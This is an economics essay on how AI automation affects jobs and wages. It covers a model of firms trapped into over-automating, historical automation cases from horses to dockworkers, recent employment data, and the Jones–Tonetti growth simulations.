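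The tax raises 10.5 for every 100 of old payroll. If the government returned all of it to the firms, they would earn the joint optimum's profit of 6.1. If it kept the money, they would end up 4.4 worse off than before AI, so they would prefer the trap. They would need about 6 of the 10.5 back to do as well as they do in the trap, but displaced workers have a better claim to that money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that a country that imposed the tax alone might drive automation abroad.

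In March they wrote that "only" such a tax can correct the problem. That is too strong even within their model, because a compulsory severance payment raises the cost of a layoff in the same way. By their formulas, a payment of about 32% of the lost wage would bring the seven firms down to 35%. They still count a gap, because severance also lowers the rate that would maximise the firms' joint profit. A subsidy of 0.30 for every task that a person still does would also work, though it would cost the government money instead of raising it. The version of the abstract that Ganz quotes in August no longer includes "only". In a November revision they write, more cautiously still, that other remedies need not eliminate the problem.

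Only a government can impose these effective measures. Firms' own fear of losing customers doesn't lead to any of them, so in the model, slowing automation depends on politics rather than markets.

### Falling wages, new firms and owners who spend

Economists usually expect falling wages to protect jobs, and in an extension of the model they do. Suppose layoffs push the wage down from 1 to 0.6. The saving per task drops from 0.7 to 0.3, and firms automate 27% of tasks instead of 65%. But workers as a group receive about 49, less than the 54.5 they received with more automation at the original wage. If the wage fell all the way to the cost of the AI, automation would stop entirely. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a "Pyrrhic resolution". Falling wages still slow automation, and each firm feels their full effect, whereas it bears only part of the sales lost through its own layoffs.

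Letting firms enter and leave the sector does not solve the problem either. Low profits could drive some firms out and leave each survivor with a larger share of the lost sales, but the gap closes only if very few remain. In the version of the model without friction, there is an odd case in which one more competitor would set off full automation and ruin everyone's profits, so potential entrants stay away. Nobody automates, workers keep their jobs, and the incumbents keep their high profits.

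The basic model unrealistically assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector. If they spent half of their profits there, firms would automate 61%. Owners' spending softens the fall in sales, but each firm still receives only a seventh of that spending. *The Demand Externality of Automation*, by Bayraktar, covers the wider economy, with households that differ in skill and wealth, and treats automation as a trade-off between higher productivity and less paid work.

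Better AI makes the trap worse. If a machine also produces more per task than a person, a firm can win customers from its rivals by automating. When every firm does this, none gains customers from the others, but all have automated more.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their simplifications (one sector, one period and identical firms) are conservative, so the real problem is likely to be worse. This is doubtful because, in their model, the money that firms pay for AI disappears. They are right that in an economy with many sectors, layoffs in one reduce sales in the others. But at 65% automation, for every 100 of its old payroll, each firm has costs of 19.5 for AI and another 21.1 for integrating it. Some of the 21.1 may be disruption that nobody is paid for, but the rest of the 40.6 is income for suppliers and their staff. If they received all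 40.6 and spent half of it in the sector, as other workers do, that would replace 20.3 of the 22.8 in lost sales.

Output is also fixed in the model, so when customers have less money, the price falls until the firms have sold everything. Workers with lower incomes then at least pay less. Albrecht calls falling prices the brake that Citrini overlooked, since people buy more of what gets cheaper. Lower prices help the firms in the trap only if people buy so much more that total spending in the sector rises. This happens in some industries, and firms there might even hire, but the model's assumptions exclude it.

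The assumption about re-employment matters most. In the example, laid-off workers lose 70% of their pay and recover none of it. If they recovered 80%, the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly would shrink from 30 points to about 9, and if they recovered everything it would vanish. If new jobs paid better than the old ones, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect re-employment to improve over time, and grant that the effect may stay too small to detect if workers find new jobs as fast as they lose them. So far, there are few signs of large-scale displacement. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear effect of AI on employment.

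"The AI Layoff Trap" also proposes a test. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so falling profits during mass layoffs would be hard to explain without the demand externality. The trap should be worst in industries with many small competitors and very capable AI. Nobody seems to have found this pattern yet. The American labour share is at a record low, which suggests, if anything, that profits are healthy.

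Economists who model the whole economy have found the same externality, but do not think it must cause a slump. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, include owners who save and invest. Automation can still depress sales in their model, but a central bank that keeps the economy at full employment turns the slump into a boom. This is hard to do because the early stages of automation raise inflation and the later ones can require interest rates below zero. They recommend employment subsidies to help. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, likewise find that AI can cause unemployment in the short run when wages are slow to fall. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas concludes that it probably can't because the necessary conditions are too extreme, though lost wages could make growth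 disappointing.

These replies mostly concern output, and a boom would not restore the market pressure to slow automation. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, firms automate as much as the technology allows, whether or not the economy is booming.

### Two stable outcomes instead of one

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) is the closest published alternative. It models local service firms, such as law practices and design studios, that all use AI already and must decide whether to also keep a full team of specialists. The team improves the service, so the firm earns more on each sale, but the firm has to pay salaries even when business is slow, while it pays for AI only when there is work to do.

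Suppose a team adds 10 to a firm's earnings for every 100 of sales, and costs 8 more in salaries. With sales of 100, the firm gains 2 by keeping the team. If other firms' layoffs have shrunk its sales to 70, the team brings in 7 and still costs 8, so the firm lays it off. Each firm therefore earns more by doing what the others do. Automating is no longer a dominant strategy, and the outcome can depend on what firms expect of each other.

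In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a tax has to last as long as displaced workers stay poorer. In Banerjee and Wang's, a temporary payment from firms that automate to firms that keep their teams is enough, because the good outcome sustains itself once firms have returned to it. Banerjee and Wang also find that local ownership can make the trap more likely, because fees for AI leave the region whoever owns the firms.

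Their version seems more realistic for work where clients value a human specialist. But the good outcome is possible only while a team earns enough more than AI alone to cover its salaries. If AI alone becomes nearly as good as a team, the 10 in the example shrinks towards zero, and every firm automates however busy it is. Automating is then the dominant strategy again, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

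### Friction as leverage

In the original example, friction limits automation far more than the fear of lost sales does. If k were 2 instead of 1, the seven firms would automate about 33% of tasks instead of 65%. If it were 0.5, they would automate all of them.

Part of this friction comes from workers. Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, point out that an AI system often has to learn a job from the worker doing it, who can leave problems unexplained or deal with customers where the software cannot record them. In April 2026, Meta began recording employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train its AI. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against this, and by June the company had scaled the programme back.

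Workers who slow down the training of an AI system have real, direct leverage over the firm that wants to automate. But that leverage ends once the system has learned the job, and firms can pay workers to give it up sooner. In Gans and Landry's model, a credible bonus for completing the training removes the slowdown.

### The trouble with monopoly

A monopolist automates least in the model because it has no rivals to bear part of the lost sales. But monopoly is a weak safeguard, because workers buy from many industries and a monopolist bears only the sales lost in its own. If its industry received 5% of workers' spending instead of 50%, it would automate 66.5% of tasks, only three percentage points less than seven competitors would in its place. A monopolist that sold workers everything they buy would automate nothing on these numbers, but one firm would then run the whole economy.

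Owners with that much power would have other ways to protect themselves. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that acts for the owners of capital as a group. Individual firms ignore how their layoffs raise the risk of revolt, but this state takes that risk into account, so it has a reason to limit automation. It can also redistribute income or repress workers. It prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is weak or capital is scarce, and repression allows still more automation. When the model starts from a democracy, growing automation gives the owners a reason to back a coup.

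## Horses, telephone operators, bank tellers and dockworkers

The damage in the layoff trap depends mostly on how much of their lost pay laid-off workers recover elsewhere. Past waves of automation give some idea of how much that might be, though none involved a machine that could also learn the jobs people moved into.

### Horses

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. In *National Perspective* (1983), the economist Wassily Leontief wrote that he expected the role of people in production to shrink, just as the role of horses had shrunk after farmers bought tractors.

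Engines at first increased demand for horses. Between 1840 and 1900, as railways spread across the United States, the number of horses and mules grew several times over, to more than 21 million, because every trainload of goods needed carting to and from the station. Extrapolating from those sixty years would have missed the later decline, which began when engines became small and cheap enough to pull a plough or a delivery van.

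Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee workers a wage they can live on. Economists sometimes argue that it will always leave work for people, because even if machines are better at everything, there are only so many of them, and it pays to use them where their lead is largest. But Gregory Clark points out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which Britain's horses could have stayed in work, and that it was too low to pay for their feed. Suppose a tractor ploughs a field for $2, and a horse eats $3 worth of oats while ploughing the same field. The farmer would use the horse for $1.50, but that would buy only half the oats it needs.

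Around 1915, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for working animals. Farmers later put nearly all of it to other uses. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about absolute disempowerment has the same form, since people also need land that somebody else may be able to use more profitably.

The usual objections to the horse analogy are that people, unlike horses, can own property, vote and learn new trades. Owning shares in the companies that automate their work would help people support themselves without wages. But the poorer half of American households owns only about 1% of the country's corporate shares, so ownership protects only a minority unless it spreads. Voters could elect governments that spread ownership or pay people an income directly, as long as governments continue to respect their votes.

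Most economists rely on the argument that people can take up new trades. Horses could pull and carry, and once engines did both, there was nothing else for them to do. But people have repeatedly moved into work that nobody had thought of when the old jobs disappeared.

### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, telephone operating was among the most common jobs for American women. An operator connected each call by plugging a cord into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, installed mechanical switches in over half its network so callers could dial for themselves.

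AT&T switched to dial telephones city by city, often converting a whole city in a single night. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) measures the effect by comparing how young women's work changed in cities that had switched with how it changed in cities that had not yet done so. The Great Depression hit both groups of cities in the middle of the period, so it cannot easily explain a difference between them.

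Automation eliminated most telephone operators' jobs, but the young women who reached working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job. Employment grew in clerical work, such as typing, and in lower-skilled service work, such as waiting tables. Some of this growth was in new kinds of work.

This is better evidence for reinstatement than a national boom in office work would be. Offices all over the country were hiring typists in the 1920s, whether or not the local telephone exchange had been automated. But young women's total employment held up in cities that had just lost their operator jobs, so other jobs must have grown faster there than elsewhere. That suggests employers created some of those jobs because the workers were available.

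A decade after the machines arrived, the women who had been operators at the time were more likely than their counterparts elsewhere to be in lower-paid work or not working at all. Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogical records to find these women in the next census, including those who had married and changed their surnames. Jobs with other employers made up for those lost, but often went to younger people.

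Employment figures also do not show how much leverage workers lose. In April 1919, about 8,000 operators in New England walked out, cut off telephone service across most of the region for six days, and won a raise. In 1947, some 350,000 telephone workers struck across the country. By then most callers could dial local calls themselves, so those calls still went through, and within weeks the strike broke up as individual unions settled separately. A typist in 1940 may have earned as good a living as an operator had in 1919, but she could not have cut off Boston's telephone service by going on strike.

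### Bank tellers and the size of demand

People who expect automation to create jobs in the occupations it threatens often cite bank tellers. James Bessen reports in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that after American banks installed cash machines, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. Tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and credit cards.

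In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), David Autor puts the number of US bank tellers at about 500,000 in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010, when the country had about 400,000 cash machines.

Bessen's mechanism is convincing, but people often overstate its effect. When each branch needs 35% fewer tellers, banks need 54% more branches to employ the same number. They opened only 43% more, so the two changes together would have cut the number of urban tellers by about 7%. Banks also had another reason to expand, since Congress made it much easier in 1994 to open branches in other states. The American population grew by more than a third between 1980 and 2010, so the number of tellers per person fell by about a fifth. Contrary to many people's expectations, cash machines did not eliminate tellers, but they probably did not create teller jobs either.

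Employment in an industry equals its output multiplied by the labour needed per unit, so jobs grow only if sales rise faster than labour per unit falls. How much sales rise depends on the elasticity of demand (not σ, the elasticity of substitution), which is roughly the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that higher productivity from AI can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how elastic the demand for its output is.

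Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units, wages are the only cost, and a new machine halves the labour that each unit needs. If the machine costs almost nothing and competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to customers, the price halves too.

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 |

In this example, jobs grow whenever the elasticity is above 1. In practice the elasticity must be higher, because wages are only part of a product's cost. If they make up half of the cost, halving the labour lowers the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise to 154 and the industry needs 77 workers instead of 141. Keeping all 100 workers would require an elasticity of about 2.4.

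Demand is sometimes that elastic, usually early in a product's life. Bessen notes that in nineteenth-century America machines replaced 98% of the labour that went into a yard of cotton cloth, yet the number of weavers grew, which means output rose more than fifty-fold. Demand could grow that much because many people had owned very few clothes and the population was growing fast. Later, when most people had enough clothes, lower prices increased sales only a little, and further automation reduced employment. Bessen found a similar rise and fall in employment in steel and cars.

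The number of bank tellers has also fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 350,000 in 2023, more than a third fewer than in 2010. Cash machines took over one task inside the branch, but banking apps give customers little reason to go there, so making branches cheaper to run no longer brings in enough business to keep the tellers employed.

Even very elastic demand protects workers only up to a point. If AI halves the labour needed per unit, sales must double to keep employment the same. If it cuts that labour by 99%, sales must rise a hundredfold. If it does all of the work, extra demand creates no jobs.

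### Dockworkers

Machines also reduced the labour needed to move a ton of cargo, but dockworkers could stop a country's trade. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union, the ILWU, decided to accept mechanisation in return for payment. Its work rules fixed the size of gangs, limited how much a crane could lift in one sling, and in some cases made men handle the same cargo twice. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) ended the rules that hindered efficient work and gave employers the right to bring in labour-saving machinery.

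In exchange, the employers paid about $29 million into a fund over five and a half years. They promised not to lay off fully registered men because of the machines, guaranteed them 35 hours' pay a week, and offered lump sums on retirement. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* describes these benefits as protection against "the impact of the machines". Casual workers, and people who might later have become dockworkers, got very little.

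Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the employers' money lasted longer than anyone had planned. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the fund still held $13 million when the agreement ended in 1966. The union voted to pay most of it to the 10,000 full-time men as bonuses of $1,200 each. The next contract raised wages and retirement payments but dropped the 35-hour guarantee.

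The timing was bad because shipping companies were just then moving to containers, which let a crane lift in a couple of minutes what a gang had spent hours loading by hand. In July 1971, 15,000 men began the first coastwide strike in 23 years, largely over job security. They stopped work for more than 130 days in all, interrupted when President Nixon's government obtained a court order sending them back. They won a new guarantee of weekly pay.

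The West Coast contract covered about 22,000 dockworkers in the early 2020s, more than had struck in 1971, because trade had grown so much. As the Pacific Maritime Association (2025) stresses, the contract still bars the union from interfering with labour-saving devices, a concession the employers had bought.

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association, which has preferred to keep the machines out. According to S&P Global (2023), its previous contract banned fully automated terminals and allowed partial automation only with protections such as retraining. Its president, Harold Daggett, showed an audience a video that blamed automation for the loss of some 600 jobs at Los Angeles and Long Beach.

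On 1 October 2024, 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association walked out. They returned to work after three days with a promise of a 62% raise over six years, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. Talks about automation continued into January. Fortune (2025) reports that the resulting deal gives ports more freedom to introduce new technology, but requires them to hire people when they do and bars full automation. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract, which lasts until September 2030.

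The longshore contract manages automation more than it prevents it, though the International Longshoremen's Association (2025) says it gives "full protections against automation". According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, employers must add one job for each semi-automated crane, including the cranes they already have, but the work still takes fewer people than it would without the technology. In New Jersey the new workers will maintain the equipment instead of operating it. The Port of Virginia had 116 of these cranes and was planning to add 36 more. The contract, published by the employers' alliance USMX, also provides for a technology committee and audits.

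Employment on these docks was already growing. S&P Global puts hours worked at 47.8 million in 2023, after growth of 4.3% a year since 2013, or about 50% in total. It estimates that the pay deal will cost $4.95 billion through 2030. So the dockworkers won large raises and six years of limits on machines in a business that was already hiring. But with wages at $63 an hour in 2030, employers will save much more from each hour of work a machine replaces than they would have in 2024.

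### Why 250 guards could threaten two ports

Few groups of workers could have won such terms. Alfred Marshall explained why in the 1890s with the example of plasterers. Builders cannot finish a house without plasterers, but plastering is a small part of its cost. If plasterers hold out for higher pay, giving in is cheaper than leaving the house unfinished. Other workers have the same advantage if nobody can replace them at short notice, everything else stops without them, and their pay is a small part of the total cost.

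In the autumn of 2026, about 250 security guards at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach had close to ideal conditions for a strike. They make up about 2% of the ILWU's workforce, according to *Strike vote by security workers threatens to halt most cargo* (Donegan, 2026), but they guard terminals that handle more than half of the two ports' cargo. Thousands of other dockworkers might have refused to cross their picket lines. The two ports handle more than 31% of US containerised cargo, and the holiday season was about to begin.

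Shortly before the two sides reached a tentative deal in November, the employers were offering to raise average full-time earnings from more than $170,000 to $198,000, according to gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026). For 250 guards, the raise would cost about $7 million a year, or 35 cents for each of the 20 million containers that the ports moved in 2025.

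A strike threat puts direct pressure on the firms that decide whether to automate, whereas the fear of losing customers puts hardly any on them. But the threat works only while cameras and software cannot run the terminal's gate, and while the terminal employs enough crane drivers and clerks for a picket line to keep out. If a terminal can run without its staff, a strike is no more use to dockworkers than it was to telephone workers in 1947, and they have only whatever protection their contract or the law gives them.

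Both can change. The East Coast contract expires in 2030, and the union won it with political help as well as its power to strike. A month before the 2024 election, President Biden declined to seek a court order against the strike, and Donald Trump backed the union against automation soon after he won.

### Call centres and young workers since 2022

Call centres should be an early test for AI, since chatbots already do a good part of the job. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, which had never happened before in a series going back to 2009. The latest year-on-year drop was the steepest.

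For a job that people have expected AI to destroy for several years, 5.3% is not much. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the wider outsourcing industry in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (2026) even describes overseas call-centre employment as "skyrocketing". These reports are hard to reconcile completely with Revelio's, but they cover different things. The Philippine figure includes information technology and other business services. Companies can also move calls from expensive countries to cheap ones while the world total shrinks, and the decline Revelio found did begin in rich countries.

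The outcomes for workers who leave call centres are less encouraging and resemble those of the telephone operators. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, better-paid office work is still growing, but only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar roles, and their median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

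The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could automate. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in their sample rose by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group. They see no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

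Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

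AI has probably caused part of this gap, but how much is still uncertain, as the researchers stress. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and ADP's records show a larger gap than national surveys do. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, adds that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring now vary more with how they are set up. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the popular alternative explanation that high rates caused it.

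The age pattern is the reverse of the one at the telephone exchanges, where the existing operators suffered and the next generation did fine. AT&T replaced a whole switchboard overnight, whereas AI takes over a job piece by piece, and a firm can respond by keeping its experienced staff and not replacing the juniors who leave. Young people may still find other work, as young women did in the 1920s, but so far that work has not quite made up for the lost jobs. Across all occupations in the sample, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 2% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, while employment in every older age group had grown.

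Firms have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. This limits workers' leverage, because people who were never hired cannot strike, and the experienced employees who could strike have not lost anything yet. Base pay has hardly changed either, so there is little sign so far of the falling wages that would make automation less attractive.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did. He thinks AI could do 95% of his own work there as a junior in the 1990s, but not the chair's work of briefing the president, testifying to Congress and sitting in meetings. This is one person's judgement about an office he knows well. If he is right, the council would keep all 35 people only if the president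 wanted three and a half times as much economic advice. It would also have to find its future chairs among people who had never done the junior job.

### When machines learn the new jobs

New kinds of work have protected workers well over the long run. David Autor and colleagues (2024) found in *New Frontiers* that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. But that figure depends on both how quickly new jobs appear and how long people do them before machines take over. Telephone operating was a new job in the late 1870s, and women did it for some forty years before AT&T began to automate it on a large scale.

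The share of workers in new jobs that machines can't yet do depends on how long machines take to learn them. Sixty per cent over 78 years means that roughly 0.8% of all employment moved into new kinds of work each year. At that rate, if machines took ten years to learn each new job, only about 8% of workers would be in such jobs at any time. If they took two years, it would be about 1.5%. AI might also speed up the invention of new work. If new jobs appeared ten times as fast, they could employ about 80% of workers in the ten-year case. In the two-year case, though, few people would spend a year or two training for a job that was about to disappear.

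Some work may stay human because customers want a person, just as Americans still keep six or seven million horses, mostly for riding. AI cannot take this work by getting better at it. The work could provide a living for many coaches, carers and musicians, depending on what people with money want to buy. It would give them little bargaining power, because a strike by musicians, unlike one by dockworkers, does not close ports.

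Economic models usually assume, rather than derive, whether people will do the new tasks. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes that they will, and that they will be as productive in them as machines are in the old ones. The labour share ends up near 60% with reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people, and near 40% without it. Even with new tasks, unemployment settles at 10% to 20% in the balanced case if a moderate part of the displacement means lost jobs instead of lower pay. With no new tasks and a larger part meaning lost jobs, unemployment approaches half the workforce.

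If AI learned the new tasks too, the simulated economy would presumably move back towards the case with a 40% labour share. That share is surprisingly high, given that machines do about 95% of the routine tasks and 99% of the cognitive ones in that case. Workers keep that much because the elasticity of substitution (σ) between people and machines is 0.6, so the few tasks left to people are scarce and well paid.

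## The Jones–Tonetti simulations: scarce human tasks as a limit on growth

The scarcity that supports wages in that simulation is an old idea in economics. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), William Baumol divided the economy into activities whose productivity keeps rising, such as making cars, and activities where the work is more or less the product, such as teaching and music. A half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would not want it played faster.

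Suppose productivity in car factories doubles and wages there double too. Orchestras have to match the wage rise or lose their players to the factories. A car still costs what it did, since it takes half the labour at twice the wage, but a concert costs twice as much. This is the Baumol effect. If the public keeps buying cars and concerts in the same proportions, a growing share of the workforce works in orchestras, and growth in the whole economy slows towards the rate of its slowest-growing sector.

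AI could have the same effect on whatever work only people can do. That work would become expensive, the people who do it would collect much of national income, and growth would slow. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this idea into a simulation of the American economy. In the March 2026 version, which carries a warning that the numbers may change, AI speeds up growth so gradually that income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.

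### A two-task economy

A small example shows how scarcity can favour workers and how that can end. People supply an amount L of one task, machines supply M of another, and both tasks matter equally. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, output is

Y = 1/(1/L + 1/M)

If firms compete for workers, the wage equals what one more unit of human work adds to output, which is Y²/L². All L units earn Y²/L, so the labour share is Y/L. With L fixed at 1, the labour share equals output.

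If M is 1, output is 0.5 and workers receive half of it. If M rises to 9, output is 0.9 and workers receive 90% of it. Their income more than triples, from 0.25 to 0.81, while the machine owners' income falls from 0.25 to 0.09 because machine work has become so plentiful. Output never exceeds 1, however many machines the owners add.

Suppose a company offers a robot that does the human task as well as a person and rents for 0.36. No firm will pay a worker more than that, so the wage drops from 0.81 to 0.36. Firms rent robots until one more would add less than 0.36 to output, which happens after five.

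| | Machine task | Human task | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Nine times as many machines | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 90% |
| Robots join the human task | 9 | 6 (5 by robots) | 3.6 | 0.36 | 10% |
| Ten times as many machines again | 90 | 60 (59 by robots) | 36 | 0.36 | 1% |

Both tasks are as essential in the last row as in the first, and σ is 0.5 throughout. By the last row, workers earn somewhat more than at the start, but output has grown 72-fold and almost all of it goes to the owners of the machines. The economist Pascual Restrepo has studied the limit in which computers can do every essential task, whereas Jones and Tonetti mostly study the long period before it.

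### How Jones and Tonetti measure past automation

Jones and Tonetti use a task model like Acemoglu and Restrepo's. They call the tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one limits the output of the whole chain. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the idea to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

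Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, so a shortage of one task hurts output even more than in the two-task example. One reason for the low value is that estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are low, and σ should be lower still. Another is that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since the late 1990s, even though computing power grew enormously. When σ is below 1, an input's share of income falls as it becomes more plentiful.

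Two further assumptions matter for workers. First, the model has no new tasks. Tilling the soil counts as the same task whether a person does it with a hoe or a satellite-guided tractor does it alone. The model therefore leaves out reinstatement, which did much to support employment in the past, and only scarcity can support wages. Second, Jones and Tonetti assume that people never regain a task once machines have taken it over, so falling wages cannot act as a brake by returning work to people.

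Their accounting starts with total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and extra capital do not explain. In the model, it grows at

baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

where the baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, along with everything else unrelated to machines. In American private business, productivity in this sense grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. To split that figure, Jones and Tonetti need to know how fast machines took over tasks.

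Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure past automation. The tool listed about 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and they took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". They had considered hiring research assistants to search the literature instead, but thought it would take too long and be hard to keep consistent.

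When machines take over a task, the same workforce can concentrate on fewer tasks, which makes each worker more productive. At σ = 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% adds 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4%, to labour productivity every year. Labour productivity, adjusted for the labour share, grew by 2.3% a year, so automation accounts for all of this growth and leaves a baseline of −0.1%. For the total to reach 1.2%, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

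Automating a task does not immediately raise productivity, because firms switch when the machine and the person cost the same. Productivity rises later because the machine keeps improving, which the person would not have done. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened, even if the machines of 1950 had improved as fast as they did.

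These numbers are sensitive to the assumptions.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Productivity growth lost by stopping in 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

The main finding holds under a different σ, but not if ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, because machines would then improve hardly any faster than people. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary, which would help but would not catch an error that ChatGPT makes every time. The abstract of the February version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave a figure of at least 5 points, while the closely related figure in the March version is 3.

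### What perfect machines would add

Before running the simulations, Jones and Tonetti ask how much richer the economy would become if machines did some fixed set of tasks infinitely well. Let s be the share of national income that currently pays for those tasks. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American output. Infinitely good and plentiful software would therefore raise output by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.5, and by about 0.9% if it were 0.3. For all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, Jones and Tonetti assume a share of one third of income, which is half of labour's two thirds. At σ = 0.3, the gain is 1.5 to the power 0.43, or about 19% (they round it to 18%). At σ = 0.75, output would more than triple. The result is therefore very sensitive to σ, which nobody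 can observe directly.

Charles Jones has since moved further towards the view that weak links strongly limit growth. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from his August essay in which output rises by only 19% when AI replaces half of all inputs. This implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.2.

The formula deliberately holds the list of automated tasks fixed, so it leaves out the most important channel. Jones and Tonetti attribute most past growth to automating more tasks. Cheap software matters more for letting machines take on new tasks than for improving what software already does.

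Jones and Tonetti use the formula to study output, but one can also use it to work out what happens to wages. Suppose office workers make up half the workforce and earn half of all wages, and machines then become infinitely good at office work.

| | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 67 |
| Office workers find no other work | 119 | 60, all to the other half |
| They all move into physical work | 148 | 25, shared by everyone |
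| They move, and buildings and machines double too | 238 | 119, shared by everyone |

If the office workers find no other work, pay for electricians and nurses rises by nearly 80% and the labour share drops only from 67% to 50%, but half the workforce earns nothing. If the office workers retrain successfully, physical work stops being scarce, machines and buildings become the bottleneck, and average pay falls by more than 60%. This calculation is pessimistic, because in practice firms would give some of the cheap workers tasks that machines do now. Once investment has caught up, everyone is better off than before, but that could take a long time, and until then the Baumol effect benefits the owners of capital.

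### Three futures that look alike

The full simulation adds a feedback loop. Firms spend part of their output on research, which improves machines much faster than it improves people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. The tasks that people still do slow this loop, because people get better at them by an assumed 0.5% a year.

Nobody knows how well machines will ever do the last few per cent of tasks, so Jones and Tonetti run three versions.

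| | Capital share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do everything | 100% | explodes |
| Human tasks dwindle but never quite vanish | about 36% | keeps accelerating, very slowly |
| 3% of tasks stay human for ever | 0% | falls towards 0.5% a year |

So the labour share ends up at zero, a little under two thirds, or 100%. The last case is like the first half of the two-task example on a much larger scale. Machine work becomes almost free, and all income goes to the people doing the tasks machines cannot do.

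Growth is almost the same in all three versions for the next 75 years, reaching about 2.5% a year in 2075. The versions differ only in the final few per cent of tasks, which the economy takes that long to reach. People still do 19% of tasks. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, people will do about 5% of tasks in 75 years. The automation rate rises somewhat in the simulation, but the 3% limit still starts to matter only towards the end.

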